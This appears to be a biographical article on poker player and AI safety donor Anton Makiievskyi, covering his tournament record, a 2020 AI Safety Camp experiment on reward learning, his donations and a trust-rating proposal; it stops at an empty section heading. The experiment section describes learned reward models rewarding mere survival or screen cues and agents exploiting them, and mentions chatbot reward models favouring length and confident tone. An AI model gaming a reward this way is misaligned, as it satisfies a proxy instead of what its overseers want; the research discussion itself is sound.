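# Anton Makiievskyi, from professional poker to AI Safety Camp and the funding of AI safety

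## Professional poker, effective altruism and the route to AI safety

Anton Makiievskyi is a former professional poker player and a private donor to AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A player of that name finished eighth in the 2011 World Series of Poker main event and won just over a million dollars. In 2020 Makiievskyi took part in AI Safety Camp, a programme in which early-career people work in small teams on AI safety research, and ran an experiment there with Max Chiswick and Liang Zhou. Makiievskyi then gave for several years on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects in public. In June 2026 grantmaking.ai, a public platform for AI safety grants, opened its first grant round, worth $1 million. In *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, the platform's lead developer, Brooks (2026), credits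 Makiievskyi with starting the platform, bringing the team together and funding the round.

There is no memoir by Makiievskyi and no known interview about his move from poker to AI. Anyone tracing his career must rely on tournament listings, forum profiles and project pages, and must first decide whether they all concern the same person.

### The tournament record

The World Series of Poker is an annual festival of tournaments in Las Vegas, and its main event costs $10,000 to enter. In 2011 the organisers ran the main event until nine players remained in July, then paused it until November, which gave the finalists the nickname "November Nine". Card Player's *Meet The November Nine* introduces Makiievskyi as a 21-year-old professional from Dnipropetrovsk and the first Ukrainian to reach a main event final table. "Professional" is a slightly odd label, since the same profile describes a student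 who had played part-time for a few years, online and in live cash games. Makiievskyi had only just turned 21, so this was also the player's first cash (a finish high enough to win prize money) in a recorded tournament.

A second profile, *Anton Makiievskyi* (2011), survives as a copy on a poker blog and is less trustworthy, but it gives more colourful detail. Makiievskyi's travel visa arrived only in late June. On the seventh day of play, Makiievskyi made a full house against Chris Moore, won a pot of 20 million chips and moved into the lead. Makiievskyi had lost the lead by the time nine players remained, and returned in November in eighth place with 13,825,000 chips. The profile lists the player's main online handle as "Unknown".

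Makiievskyi went out early at the final table. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ukraine’s Makiievskyi finishes in eighth place*, he went all in for 10.5 million chips with a king and a queen, and Pius Heinz of Germany called with a pair of nines. The two hands had nearly equal chances before the shared cards were dealt. The first three cards were a king and two jacks, which put Makiievskyi ahead. The fourth was a nine, which gave Heinz a full house, according to Card Player's *Anton Makiievskyi Finishes 8th In WSOP Main Event* (2011), and the last card did not help Makiievskyi. He won $1,010,015 for eighth place.

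The fullest list of results is Card Player's *Anton Makiievskyi Poker Results*, with six cashes over eleven years:

| Date | Event | Buy-in | Place | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | World Series of Poker Europe, no-limit hold'em shootout | $4,611 | 19 | $9,235 |
| November 2011 | World Series of Poker, main event | $10,000 | 8 | $1,010,015 |
| June 2012 | World Series of Poker, deuce-to-seven draw lowball | $1,500 | 29 | $2,593 |
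| June 2012 | World Series of Poker, no-limit hold'em | $1,000 | 176 | $2,214 |
| July 2015 | World Series of Poker, no-limit hold'em | $10,000 | 183 | $40,433 |
| August 2022 | European Poker Tour, Barcelona, no-limit hold'em | $2,358 | 270 | $3,914 |

Card Player lists gross winnings of $1,068,404 for Makiievskyi, all but $58,389 of it from one tournament. The list leaves out entry fees for tournaments in which he won nothing, and it would not show any share of the winnings that went to backers (tournament players often sell part of their potential winnings in advance). It also excludes cash games and counts online results only where Card Player can confirm the player's real name.

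Makiievskyi therefore probably earned a living at poker through play that this table doesn't record. The stakes, poker sites, screen name, years of full-time play and date of stopping are all unknown. The Barcelona result came two years after AI Safety Camp, but entering one tournament hardly makes someone a professional again. No public source confirms or rules out that the 2011 prize led to the later giving.

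### Matching the player, the donor and the Mckiev account

The 2011 finalist and the AI safety donor are very likely the same person, but this is an inference, as no known public statement confirms it. It rests on the name, in an uncommon spelling with a double "i", and on the donor's own background. Anton Makiievskyi's profile on Manifund has a one-word biography, "gambler". It would be quite a coincidence if two serious poker players shared the same unusual transliteration.

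A second inference is that Makiievskyi is behind the account Mckiev, which has posted on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good with money and careers. The first line of the account's EA Forum biography is "Former professional poker player". The handle looks like a contraction of the surname, or a pun on Kiev, the player's home according to the 2011 profile.

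Better evidence comes from the discussion under the grantmaking.ai announcement. On 1 July 2026 a commenter asked whether the round would cover resilience to AI catastrophes or only their prevention. Mckiev replied with a personal definition of existential risk as the risk of extinction and of "permanent drastic curtailment of humanity's potential". Brooks had used nearly the same words in the announcement to describe who should apply. Five days later Mckiev encouraged a volunteer researcher to apply when ready and gave an impression of how much money was available to good applicants. Both replies read much more like those of somebody with a stake in the round than those of a bystander, though a bystander could have written either.

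Marcus Abramovitch, a reviewer for the round, is the one other person in the announcement who fits the poker half of the description. Brooks describes him as a professional trader, poker player and forecaster who has given away more than $1.5 million. But the handle looks nothing like his name, and Mckiev has written about using a Russian-speaking poker forum, which suits a Ukrainian player better. It is reasonable to read the account's comments as Makiievskyi's, though nobody has confirmed outright that the account is his.

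### The giving pledge, utilitarianism and crypto

The rest of the Mckiev biography is three short lines, one of which is "10% Pledge #6396 with GivingWhatWeCan". The organisation Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income, normally for the rest of their working lives, to the charities they believe will do the most good with it. The pledge is public and not legally binding. The profile gives no date for Mckiev's pledge. In an undated comment, Mckiev reported the "best donation year so far", both in absolute terms and in relative ones, presumably as a share of income.

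Another line in Makiievskyi's profile is "Aspiring hedonic utilitarian". Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everybody's well-being, with each individual's well-being counting equally. "Hedonic" means that well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, rather than, say, getting what one wants. People who find the theory convincing but its demands hard to meet often add "aspiring" out of modesty. This view often leads people to worry about extinction, since a utilitarian who counts future people has to count all the happy lives that extinction would prevent. It is unclear from the profile whether Makiievskyi came to worry about extinction this way.

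The last is "Crypto enthusiast". In a comment about tax, Mckiev described hoping to move awkward assets into a charitable fund and stop worrying about the paperwork. Mckiev had looked at donor-advised funds, which hold money that is already legally donated and let the donor recommend gifts to charities, but they allowed too few kinds of investment. Mckiev wanted a full brokerage account and a full crypto exchange account, both free of tax because the earnings would all go to charity in the end. This suggests that Mckiev meant to keep trading and give away the proceeds, which goes well beyond donating a tenth of a salary.

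### Poker players in effective altruism

Other poker players besides Makiievskyi were involved in effective altruism. In 2014 four poker professionals, Liv Boeree, Igor Kurganov, Phil Gruissem and Stefan Huber, founded Raising for Effective Giving, a nonprofit that spreads the movement's ideas among their peers. According to the EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*, the group encourages players to pledge a percentage of their income to effective charities.

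Good poker players and effective altruists both make decisions using expected value, the average result of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a player must pay $100 for a 30 per cent chance at a pot of $400. The expected value is 0.3 × $400 − $100, or $20, so the player should pay, even though they will lose the money seven times out of ten. Effective altruists apply the same reasoning to charity, and will back a project that will probably fail, provided that success would do enough good. Chiswick, Makiievskyi's future teammate, argued in a conversation that the writer and podcast host Patrick McKenzie published as *AI, poker, and mind games, with Max Chiswick* that poker makes people better reasoners because it trains them to think in expected values and then to act on the answer even when angry.

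No public evidence connects Makiievskyi to Raising for Effective Giving or shows that it recruited him. The group began three years after the 2011 final table.

### AI Safety Camp in 2020

AI Safety Camp is a training programme whose participants learn by working on a concrete project. Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick write in *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* that teams of early-career researchers first collaborate online and then normally meet in person for ten intensive days. Because of COVID-19, the organisers moved the entire fourth camp, held in 2020, online at short notice.

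Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, answered a donor's question years later in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* by saying that the third and fourth editions were the lowest in quality. He blamed burnout for the third and the sudden switch for the fourth, and said that both had very small budgets. The following year, the camp received $120,000 from two funders. The organisers' list of grants to projects that began at the camp has one entry for the fourth edition, $5,000 for a survey.

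Chris Leong, who attended in 2020 and later returned to lead a project, was more positive. Leong wrote under Ellen's appeal that the edition had "delivered immense value" through the chance to debate AI safety with knowledgeable peers. Both judgements can be true, because an edition that produces little research can still give newcomers their first serious conversations about the subject, which is much of the camp's purpose.

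Most of the figures on the camp's wider results come from its own appeals for money. On Manifund, the organisers reported 74 teams and 251 participants over eight editions. In a later appeal, Ellen also listed 43 jobs in AI safety and ten organisations founded by alumni. It is hard to say how many of those people would have entered the field anyway. The organisers eventually came to see the online format as an advantage, because it saves the cost of venues and plane tickets and lets people take part from their own time zone alongside a job or a degree. They also came to rely on research leads, who bring a project and interview their own teammates. Makiievskyi evidently thought well enough of the programme to give money to three later editions.

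### Max Chiswick and Liang Zhou

Two of the three members of the 2020 team were poker players. Chiswick says he always had a deck of cards in his pocket in high school. He began playing online at 18 and finished college in 2008, during both the financial crisis and the poker boom, which made the choice of profession "pretty easy". He played online for about five years, mostly on PokerStars. He told McKenzie that he played at least 16 tables at once and often 24, the most the site allowed, with statistics on each opponent displayed beside their name. A disciplined player can manage many games at once by folding most hands without much thought and concentrating on the few that need it.

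Chiswick then took a master's degree at the Technion in Israel, where he did a project on poker AI. Most of the important research on poker programs was happening at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Alberta, and he described his own project as smaller. His earlier work led more directly to the camp's subject than anyone else's on the team, since poker programs and the game-playing agents the team studied both have to learn how to act from rewards.

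Afterwards Chiswick turned to teaching. He built an online tutorial that explains AI through poker and has readers write simple bots for simplified versions of the game, and later co-founded Poker Camp, a series of in-person courses. In a later note on the essay *Poker is a bad game for teaching epistemics*, its author recalls that Chiswick cornered them at a conference and convinced them that poker could sharpen people's reasoning after all. The two then ran a trial course on building AIs that play poker and other games. Chiswick died a few weeks after the interview with McKenzie, who added a note about his death in mid-January 2025.

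The team's project page lists Liang Zhou without a biography, and the name is too common to match reliably to any later researcher. It is also unclear how the three came to work together. Makiievskyi and Chiswick may have known each other from poker or met through the camp.

The earliest dated sign of Makiievskyi's concern about AI is the 2020 camp, but how and when the concern began is unknown. It probably began earlier, since people seldom give up months of spare time to a research programme on a problem they have only just heard of. It may have come from reading online, from friends in poker or from the utilitarian ethics on the forum profile. Between the final table in November 2011 and the camp, the public record of Makiievskyi's life consists of three tournament cashes, the last in July 2015.

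## The 2020 AI Safety Camp experiment on reward learning

At the 2020 camp, Makiievskyi, Chiswick and Zhou worked on reward learning, a way of training an AI agent when nobody can write down exactly what it should be rewarded for. Such agents learn by reinforcement, which means they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and shift towards behaviour that earns more of it. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most real tasks have no score, and a hand-written substitute can go badly wrong. Makiievskyi and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for cleaning up broken glass and therefore smashes more glass.

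Reward learning replaces the hand-written rule with a trained model. People judge which examples of behaviour are better, the model learns to predict rewards that agree with those judgements, and an agent then trains to maximise the predicted rewards. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed this as a route to agents that act as their users intend. However, an agent may reach situations unlike any in the examples and keep maximising the model's predictions even if they are wrong there. The team therefore asked whether a reward model trained on some levels of a game still works on levels outside its training. They did not get a clear answer, because their models seemed to have learned very little about the games.

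### Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

The team first read about a 2017 method by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which people watch pairs of short clips and pick the better one. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) write in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that this takes thousands of labels, collected while the agent trains. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), needs only a small set of recorded runs, or demonstrations, ranked from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs to compare, and nobody has to supervise the agent afterwards. The code was also public, and the team chose T-REX.

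Sixty-six comparisons are very few for a neural network that learns from images, so T-REX cuts the demonstrations into snippets. It picks two demonstrations at random, takes a snippet of equal length from each, and labels the snippet from the better demonstration as better. For most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues made 6,000 pairs, with snippets of 50 to 100 observations. Many of the labels must be wrong, because the worse demonstration sometimes supplies the better snippet, and the method relies on these errors averaging out.

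The network gives each observation *s* a predicted reward. T-REX adds up the predictions over each snippet, and its loss function (the quantity that training tries to make small) compares the two sums:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \frac{e^{B}}{e^{W} + e^{B}}$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable weights, B for the sum of the network's predictions over the better snippet of a pair, and W for the sum over the worse one. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the correct ranking.

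Suppose the better snippet has three observations with predicted rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, totalling 2, and the worse one has 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, totalling 1. The fraction e² / (e¹ + e²) gives a probability of about 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the network had the sums reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training would then adjust the weights to raise the better snippet's total relative to the other.

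The formula uses only the total rewards and doesn't identify which observation deserved the reward, so the network can reduce the loss by using anything on the screen that correlates with a higher ranking. Brown and colleagues masked the score and the number of remaining lives to guard against one such shortcut.

The agents beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. In Breakout, they averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. They scored no points in Hero, a maze game with several objectives.

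### Why generated levels make a better test

Atari games always present the same levels in the same order, so an agent that scores well may have learned to play or may have largely memorised what to do at each point. The same doubt applies to a reward model trained only on those levels.

Procgen, a set of 16 simple games, was built to remove this doubt. Software generates each level, varying the layout, the artwork, and when and where objects appear, so researchers can train agents on one set of levels and test them on another in the same game. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as on Atari. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried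 over. In the main experiments, where levels did vary, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they did about as well on new levels as on familiar ones.

These results concern agents that train on the true score. The team wanted to know whether the same problem affects the reward model, which comes a step earlier.

### The pipeline and the design

The team first trained agents on the true score with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves an agent in small steps. They saved checkpoints (copies of each agent) throughout training, which gave them agents at every skill level from very poor to good. They then had the checkpoints play different levels and recorded the runs as demonstrations. They trained T-REX reward models on some of these demonstrations and tested them on others. Finally, they modified PPO so that new agents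 could train on the predicted reward instead of the true one.

After playing the games themselves, they picked four that differed in gameplay and rewards. In Coinrun the player dodges enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. Fruitbot rewards eating fruit and penalises picking up anything else. Starpilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and in Bigfish a small fish grows by eating other fish.

For each game, the team recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level and by a randomly chosen checkpoint. They set aside 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. They trained 45 reward models per game, using sets of 9, 12, 15, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations and five random seeds for each size. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so comparing several seeds shows how much the results depend on chance. The smallest size, 9, was just below the 12 demonstrations that had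 been enough for Brown and colleagues. The team expected small sets to lead to overfitting and larger ones to help the models pick up finer differences.

The team used the game's true score instead of human rankings, which gave them labels without human effort and let them check the model's predictions. They measured the correlation between predicted and true reward, and the model's accuracy, which was the share of snippet pairs for which it correctly identified the snippet from the higher-scoring run.

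Coinrun was an awkward choice for a method based on rankings. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* explains that the coin is the only source of reward and is always worth the same amount. Every run earns either the full reward or none, so ranking runs by score can only sort them into two groups.

### Decent accuracy, poor rewards

The accuracy was decent, so the models had learned something. But the correlations were erratic, and some were strongly negative, so in those cases the models tended to give higher rewards to worse play. Early on, the team tried taking the absolute value of the predicted reward. This removed some of the negative correlations, but they found little justification for it and dropped it. New agents trained on the learned rewards did very badly.

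These results come from a July 2020 draft with placeholders where the plots should be. It gives no numbers for accuracy or correlation, and doesn't say whether the larger training sets helped.

To see what the models were doing, the team plotted the predicted reward over the course of sample runs. The predictions repeatedly started negative and gradually rose. Their running total would therefore fall and then climb, which is presumably why the team called the pattern a "U" shape. A model that simply rated later moments higher would produce the same curve. The team concluded that their model was "barely learning anything about the environment, if at all".

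This reward fails badly in Coinrun, where collecting the coin ends the level. An agent that received more reward the longer it played would do best to stay alive and avoid the coin.

It was less clear how a model could distinguish early from late in a run on a level it had never seen. The team suspected that it used the backgrounds. Procgen has a fixed number of them, so the same pictures appear in training and test levels, and a model might learn to recognise how far a familiar picture had scrolled. In July they still planned to remove the backgrounds and see whether the pattern disappeared. Backgrounds are unlikely to be the only clue, at least in Bigfish, where the size of the player's fish roughly indicates how far the run has progressed.

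T-REX may have pushed the models towards this rule. On Atari, Brown and colleagues never started the better run's snippet earlier in the game than the worse run's. They found that this worked better than choosing the starting points freely, probably in part because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. The draft doesn't mention whether the team's version kept this restriction. If it did, a model that only tracked time would have had an advantage on nearly every training pair. It would also have scored well on accuracy if the team drew the test pairs in the same way, which would explain how the models could have decent accuracy but such poor correlations.

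The team reexamined the T-REX paper and came to doubt its results as well. They saw little evidence that its agents had learned anything beyond surviving longer, which usually raises the score in the games Brown and colleagues used. The paper offers some support for this view. On Pong, the learned reward came to favour long games without a clear winner. Brown and colleagues also mapped every predicted reward to a value between 0 and 1 before training their Atari agents, so an agent gained a little reward from each extra moment of play, whatever was happening on screen.

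But survival can't explain the paper's results with simulated robots, because those demonstrations all lasted 1,000 steps. One robot, HalfCheetah, learned from its weakest set of demonstrations to travel nearly four times as far as it did in the best of them. The team's criticism is plausible for several of the Atari games but too harsh for the method as a whole.

### True snippet rewards and the missing penalties

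In its most informative test, the team deliberately cheated by labelling each snippet with the true reward earned within it, instead of the ranking of the whole run. The reward models became much better in various games, which suggests that the network could learn from the images and that much of the trouble came from the inherited labels. This couldn't serve as a solution, because reward learning is meant for tasks in which nobody knows the true reward. But the result makes the older method of Christiano and colleagues look more attractive, because in that method people judge the short clips directly.

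One fault remained in Fruitbot. The predicted total rose when the agent ate fruit, as it should, but did not fall when the agent picked up something harmful. The team suggested that trained agents learn to avoid penalties, so the demonstrations contain many harmless passes and few collisions, and the model learns to treat the harmful objects as neutral. They weren't fully convinced, because they had deliberately included poor players, and a fair number of those players' runs did incur penalties. Adding more low-quality demonstrations in preliminary trials had also made no difference. They couldn't rule out a mistake in their code either.

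The draft does not answer the original question of whether a reward model generalizes, because it does not show that the team had a model that worked even on its training levels. The team first suspected that T-REX couldn't cope with generated levels at all. To check, they rearranged Procgen levels into fixed sequences that imitated Atari, but they had no solid results from this by the time of the draft.

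### The attempt to use EPIC

Early in the project, the team heard that the researcher Adam Gleave was working on a better way to evaluate reward models. Gleave sent them a working paper and the code for the method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). They spent a few days trying to fit it into their pipeline but failed, and they wondered whether their training objective was not good enough.

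EPIC would have been useful because both of the team's other tests are ambiguous. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) explain in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that training an agent on the learned reward can mislead in two ways. The agent may perform badly because the training algorithm failed to exploit a good reward. It may also perform well even though the reward is bad. For example, if the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, the agent will go to A and appear fine. If A is unavailable, it will go to C, the user's least preferred option.

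Plain correlation has a different weakness. Suppose the true reward pays only for the coin, while the learned one also pays for each step towards it and takes the payment back for each step away. Moment by moment the two look quite different, yet the best way to play is the same under both. Gleave and colleagues deal with this by first converting each reward function R into a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma M$$

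In this formula the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*. *m*(*s*) is the average reward for taking a random action in state *s* and landing in a random next state, M is the average of *m* over random states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last three terms together cancel out any reward that the agent gains by approaching a goal and loses by moving away. EPIC then converts the correlation ρ between the two standard forms into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites.

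With EPIC, the team might have found that some of their poor correlations were harmless, but it probably wouldn't have vindicated the models, because the new agents played so badly. EPIC also has limits. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can query a learned reward on situations outside the data it was trained on, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is "sound", which roughly means that a small distance between two rewards doesn't guarantee that an agent trained on one will score nearly as well on the other.

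### Second thoughts about the method

By July the team were no longer sure that T-REX was worth pursuing, and thought it might have been better to start with an earlier, more fundamental method. They planned to try the 2017 method and a 2018 successor, although both had less working code available and the team would probably have to write much of it themselves. They were also preparing to run the pipeline on Atari, simulated robots and Safety Gym, a set of environments for safety research, to compare the results with those from Procgen.

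According to the project's code repository, Makiievskyi and colleagues investigated two reward learning architectures and had no time for others. One was T-REX, and the plans in the draft suggest that the other was one of the two older methods. The team wrote as "we" in all the project's texts and did not specify who did which part.

### Later research on whether reward models generalize

Later work has found similar problems in more capable systems. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), McKinney, Duan and colleagues, including Gleave, showed that a learned reward can fail when a new agent trains on it from scratch, which researchers may miss if they only look at the agent that trained alongside it. They called for more tests with fresh agents, which the camp team had already been running. Most research has since moved to the reward models that companies use to train chatbots,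 many of which learn from comparisons with essentially the same formula as T-REX. *Generalization Analogies* tested such models on 69 kinds of change between training and test data, and found that by default they favour text that sounds like the internet over text that follows instructions. The shortcuts are now well known: *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting and a confident tone among them, and in *RM-Distiller* (2026) a standard reward model relied on superficial patterns in a test designed to expose such biases. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could match an answer's style to what the user had asked for. The best one picked the right answer out of two 70 per cent of the time and out of four 49 per cent of the time, compared with 50 and 25 per cent for guessing. Rewarding progress isn't always a mistake, however. In *PROGRESSOR*, Ayalew (2025) trains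 robots on a deliberate estimate of how far along a task is, and lowers the estimate for unfamiliar observations so that the robot can't earn reward just by ending up somewhere strange.

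## Donations and proposals on trust, whistleblowing and charity gambling

Makiievskyi's earliest recorded gifts on Manifund date from 2023, three years after the camp. They went to Joseph Bloom, an independent AI safety researcher, in instalments of $790, $10 and $200. By November 2026, Manifund listed 28 completed donations from Makiievskyi, totalling $390,805. The site gives only rough ages for donations, such as "over 1 year ago", so most of the dates are accurate to within a few months.

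### The Manifund ledger

Makiievskyi had given only about $8,100 by the autumn of 2023, but that winter gave $100,000 to ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander that funds small projects in many fields. The six gifts of $20,000 or more make up 91 per cent of the total donated.

| Purpose | Gifts | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, videos and content creators on AI risk | 5 | $176,992 | 45% |
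| ACX Grants | 1 | $100,000 | 26% |
| AI Safety Camp | 3 | $62,600 | 16% |
| Effective altruism groups and media | 6 | $39,600 | 10% |
| AI safety research and hackathons | 9 | $9,100 | 2% |
| Other | 4 | $2,513 | 1% |

Nearly half of the money paid for telling the public about AI, mostly through a $150,000 gift to a documentary and $20,000 for content creators. Very little went directly to research, which is a bit surprising for a donor who entered the field through a technical experiment. Most of the effective altruism money went to two countries far from the movement's centres. Effective giving in New Zealand received $25,000, and a community in the Philippines received $10,750.

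Makiievskyi rarely explained these choices in public. Mckiev did once thank Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, for clearly explaining why it deserved donations, and promised to give. The ledger lists a $200 gift to Lightcone, but this may not be the donation Mckiev meant.

Manifund also lets people buy a stake in a project, in the hope that a later funder will buy it if the project succeeds. Makiievskyi made 13 such investments, at a listed cost of about $19,900. They include $5,000 (later returned) in a journal of psychiatry and psychology, $4,250 in a book on education for parents and $2,500 in legal work against cruelty on chicken farms. These were speculative purchases, so they don't count towards the donations, but they show wider interests, such as animal welfare, which appears only among the investments.

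### The documentary "Making God"

*Making God* is a feature-length film about the race to build artificial general intelligence, for viewers who know little about AI. In about May 2025, Makiievskyi asked on the film's Manifund page how much the filmmakers had raised and how much more they needed. Connor Axiotes, the executive producer, replied that they had raised about $140,000 and needed roughly another $150,000 to finish filming, plus $351,000 for editing, music and other post-production work.

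Makiievskyi then gave the film $150,000, probably in July or August. Manifund's *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*, a progress report of 4 July, still put the funding gap at just over that amount. The gift was about three quarters of what the film had raised on its page by August, and it very likely paid for most of the remaining filming.

Michaël Trazzi, who had made an AI documentary, had doubts about the project. He calculated that the whole film would cost at least $730,000, which put it in roughly the top tenth of budgets in a survey of 74 British documentary makers. He thought some of the planned spending was careless, such as $40,000 for stock footage of places the crew could film cheaply. He also asked whether private investors would profit from a sale while donors got nothing back, and he couldn't see what original story would connect the interviews.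 Trazzi still wanted the film to succeed, but pointed out that a documentary of this kind needs a major distributor to have much effect.

The filmmakers reported that they had raised or secured about $1.6 million by March 2026 and had partnered with an established production company. In July they reported that the film was fully financed. Makiievskyi's $150,000 gift is less than a tenth of the $1.6 million, but it came when the film had few large backers. In late 2026 Axiotes expected to finish the film in early 2027 and had submitted it to several major festivals. Axiotes declined to put a number on the chance of a sale to a big streaming service. It is too early to tell whether Makiievskyi's money was well spent, because that depends on whether the film finds an audience.

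### Three gifts to AI Safety Camp

Makiievskyi gave $2,600 to the camp's 10th edition, $20,000 to the 11th and $40,000 to the 12th. The first gift arrived in the winter of 2024–25, months after the organisers had found the money for their own salaries, and it probably went towards stipends for participants. According to Ellen, the 10th edition cost $189,000, including $110,000 for three organisers and $76,000 for stipends.

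The 11th edition was in more danger. In its funding appeal, Ellen listed what different sums would pay for. With $15,000, the organisers would support ten projects but not run a full programme. With $40,000, plus an estimated $21,000 left over from earlier camps, they could pay two organisers $30,500 each and run the edition with 25 projects. A third organiser would take $70,000, and stipends for everyone would take $300,000.

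The list of payments shows that by about February 2025, 18 gifts from other people, including one of $12,020, came to exactly $20,000. Makiievskyi's $20,000 brought the total to exactly $40,000. Both large donors were probably aiming for the threshold. Only about $5,200 arrived later, so without Makiievskyi the appeal would have fallen well short of funding a full edition, unless somebody else had made up the difference. Makiievskyi left no comment under the appeal.

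The gift to the 12th edition mattered even more to its appeal. By 24 January 2026, the appeal had raised nothing towards its $20,000 minimum, below which Manifund returns the money to donors. Makiievskyi gave $40,000 a few weeks later, and all other donors gave a total of $290. Ellen told donors in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large funder of AI safety, would match each dollar, with up to $90,000 still available. Another version of the appeal, apparently later, lists $50,000 as still available. The $40,000 difference equals Makiievskyi's gift, which suggests that the fund matched it in full.

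AI Safety Camp kept running out of money despite its many grateful alumni. Linda Linsefors, a departing organiser, blamed the general shortage of funding since the 2022 collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors to AI safety. Ellen said the Survival and Flourishing Fund had been swamped by about 100 applications, and that one of its advisers had called themselves "a big believer" in the camp even though it received no main grant. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus who gave $5,500, thought the usual funders had underrated the camp since its first edition.

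The organisers' figures give a rough estimate of what a donation buys. They expected 40 projects to involve just over 150 people, so the 10th edition's 32 projects probably had about 120, at roughly $1,600 each. If one participant in six goes on to a job in AI safety, as the earlier totals of 43 jobs and 251 participants suggest, the camp spends a little under $10,000 per job. If half of those people would have found such a job anyway, the cost of each additional researcher doubles to nearly $20,000. That still looks cheap compared with a year's salary, though the 50% figure is only a guess. Several alumni commented under the appeal that the camp had brought them into the field at least a year earlier, but alumni who had wasted their time there were less likely to comment.

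Donors had other doubts. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, gave $1,000 but was confused by larger donors' lack of enthusiasm. He also mentioned a claim by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, that the camps were getting worse. Linsefors replied that this was one person's opinion. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so she expected any given reader to dislike most of the projects. Chris Leong, otherwise a strong supporter, wanted stricter selection because newcomers can't easily tell which projects are worth their time. Linsefors answered that each project already has to explain how it could make a difference.

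Chen also disliked the camp's support for campaigns to stop or pause AI development. Ellen, who believes advanced AI can't be controlled, was most excited about those projects, but said the camp hosted about five times as many other projects. A donor who thinks pausing AI is harmful therefore has some reason to hold back, though most of the money supports other work.

### Ratings on a poker forum and EigenKarma

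Poker players regularly lend each other money and back each other in tournaments, which requires trust, often between people who have never met. Mckiev described a rating system on the most popular Russian-speaking poker forum that addressed this. Members could rate each other from −100 to 100, and others could look up the ratings before a deal. Mckiev found the system "super useful" for telling who was trustworthy.

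Anyone can inflate a simple total of such ratings by opening a hundred accounts and praising themselves. Mckiev suggested giving more weight to ratings from people whom others trust. This was the idea behind EigenKarma, a reputation system that Henrik Karlsson and others had proposed for online communities. EigenKarma builds on an older method, EigenTrust, which starts from how much each person directly trusts each of the others. Karma3 Labs' *Local Trust* notes that this trust need not be mutual.

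Suppose Anna rates Boris 100 and Vera 0, Boris gives each of the others 50, and Vera rates Anna 100 and Boris 0. In a simple total, Anna has 150 points, Boris 100 and Vera 50. For the other method, each person divides their own trust score among the people they rate, in proportion to the ratings. Anna passes all of hers to Boris, Boris passes half of his to each of the others, and Vera passes all of hers to Anna. The scores *t* must therefore satisfy

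$$t_A = \tfrac{1}{2}t_B + t_V, \qquad t_B = t_A, \qquad t_V = \tfrac{1}{2}t_B$$

If the scores add up to 1, the solution is 0.4 for Anna, 0.4 for Boris and 0.2 for Vera. These scores form an eigenvector, meaning that passing the trust around once more leaves them unchanged. Boris has caught up with Anna because all of his support comes from her, while half of hers comes from Vera, who is less trusted.

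If Vera creates a thousand fake accounts that all rate her 100, her simple total rises by 100,000 points. Her trust score stays the same because nobody trusts the fake accounts, so they have no trust to pass on. Mckiev therefore thought the method could allow anonymous ratings and still resist botnets. It would fail if someone fooled a trusted member into rating one of the fakes.

EigenTrust normally counts negative ratings as zero, since nobody can pass on a negative share of trust. A known cheat would then look the same as an unrated newcomer, and a lender needs to tell them apart. The poker forum's plain −100 is more useful for that.

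EigenKarma would normally calculate trust from each user's own point of view, using the upvotes they already give to posts. Mckiev liked that this required nothing extra from users, but noticed that people who post a lot would collect more upvotes than they deserve. The suggested fix was to limit how many of one person's upvotes for another could count. Mckiev also asked about an optional layer on top of Twitter that would read the posts and likes of people who signed up, along with those of perhaps 100,000 popular accounts, and build each user a personal feed. *EigenKarma* also raises the possibility of using likes and retweets this way.

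Some readers worried that personal scores would trap people in bubbles, or that a community would lose its shared sense of what it values. Karlsson's side replied to the second worry that a forum could show everyone the scores as its moderators see them. This would restore a common view but give the moderators a lot of power. Another critic thought people were too complicated for linear algebra. A defender replied that the scores only had to be helpful. The project was later more or less abandoned.

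### Anonymous whistleblowing at AI companies

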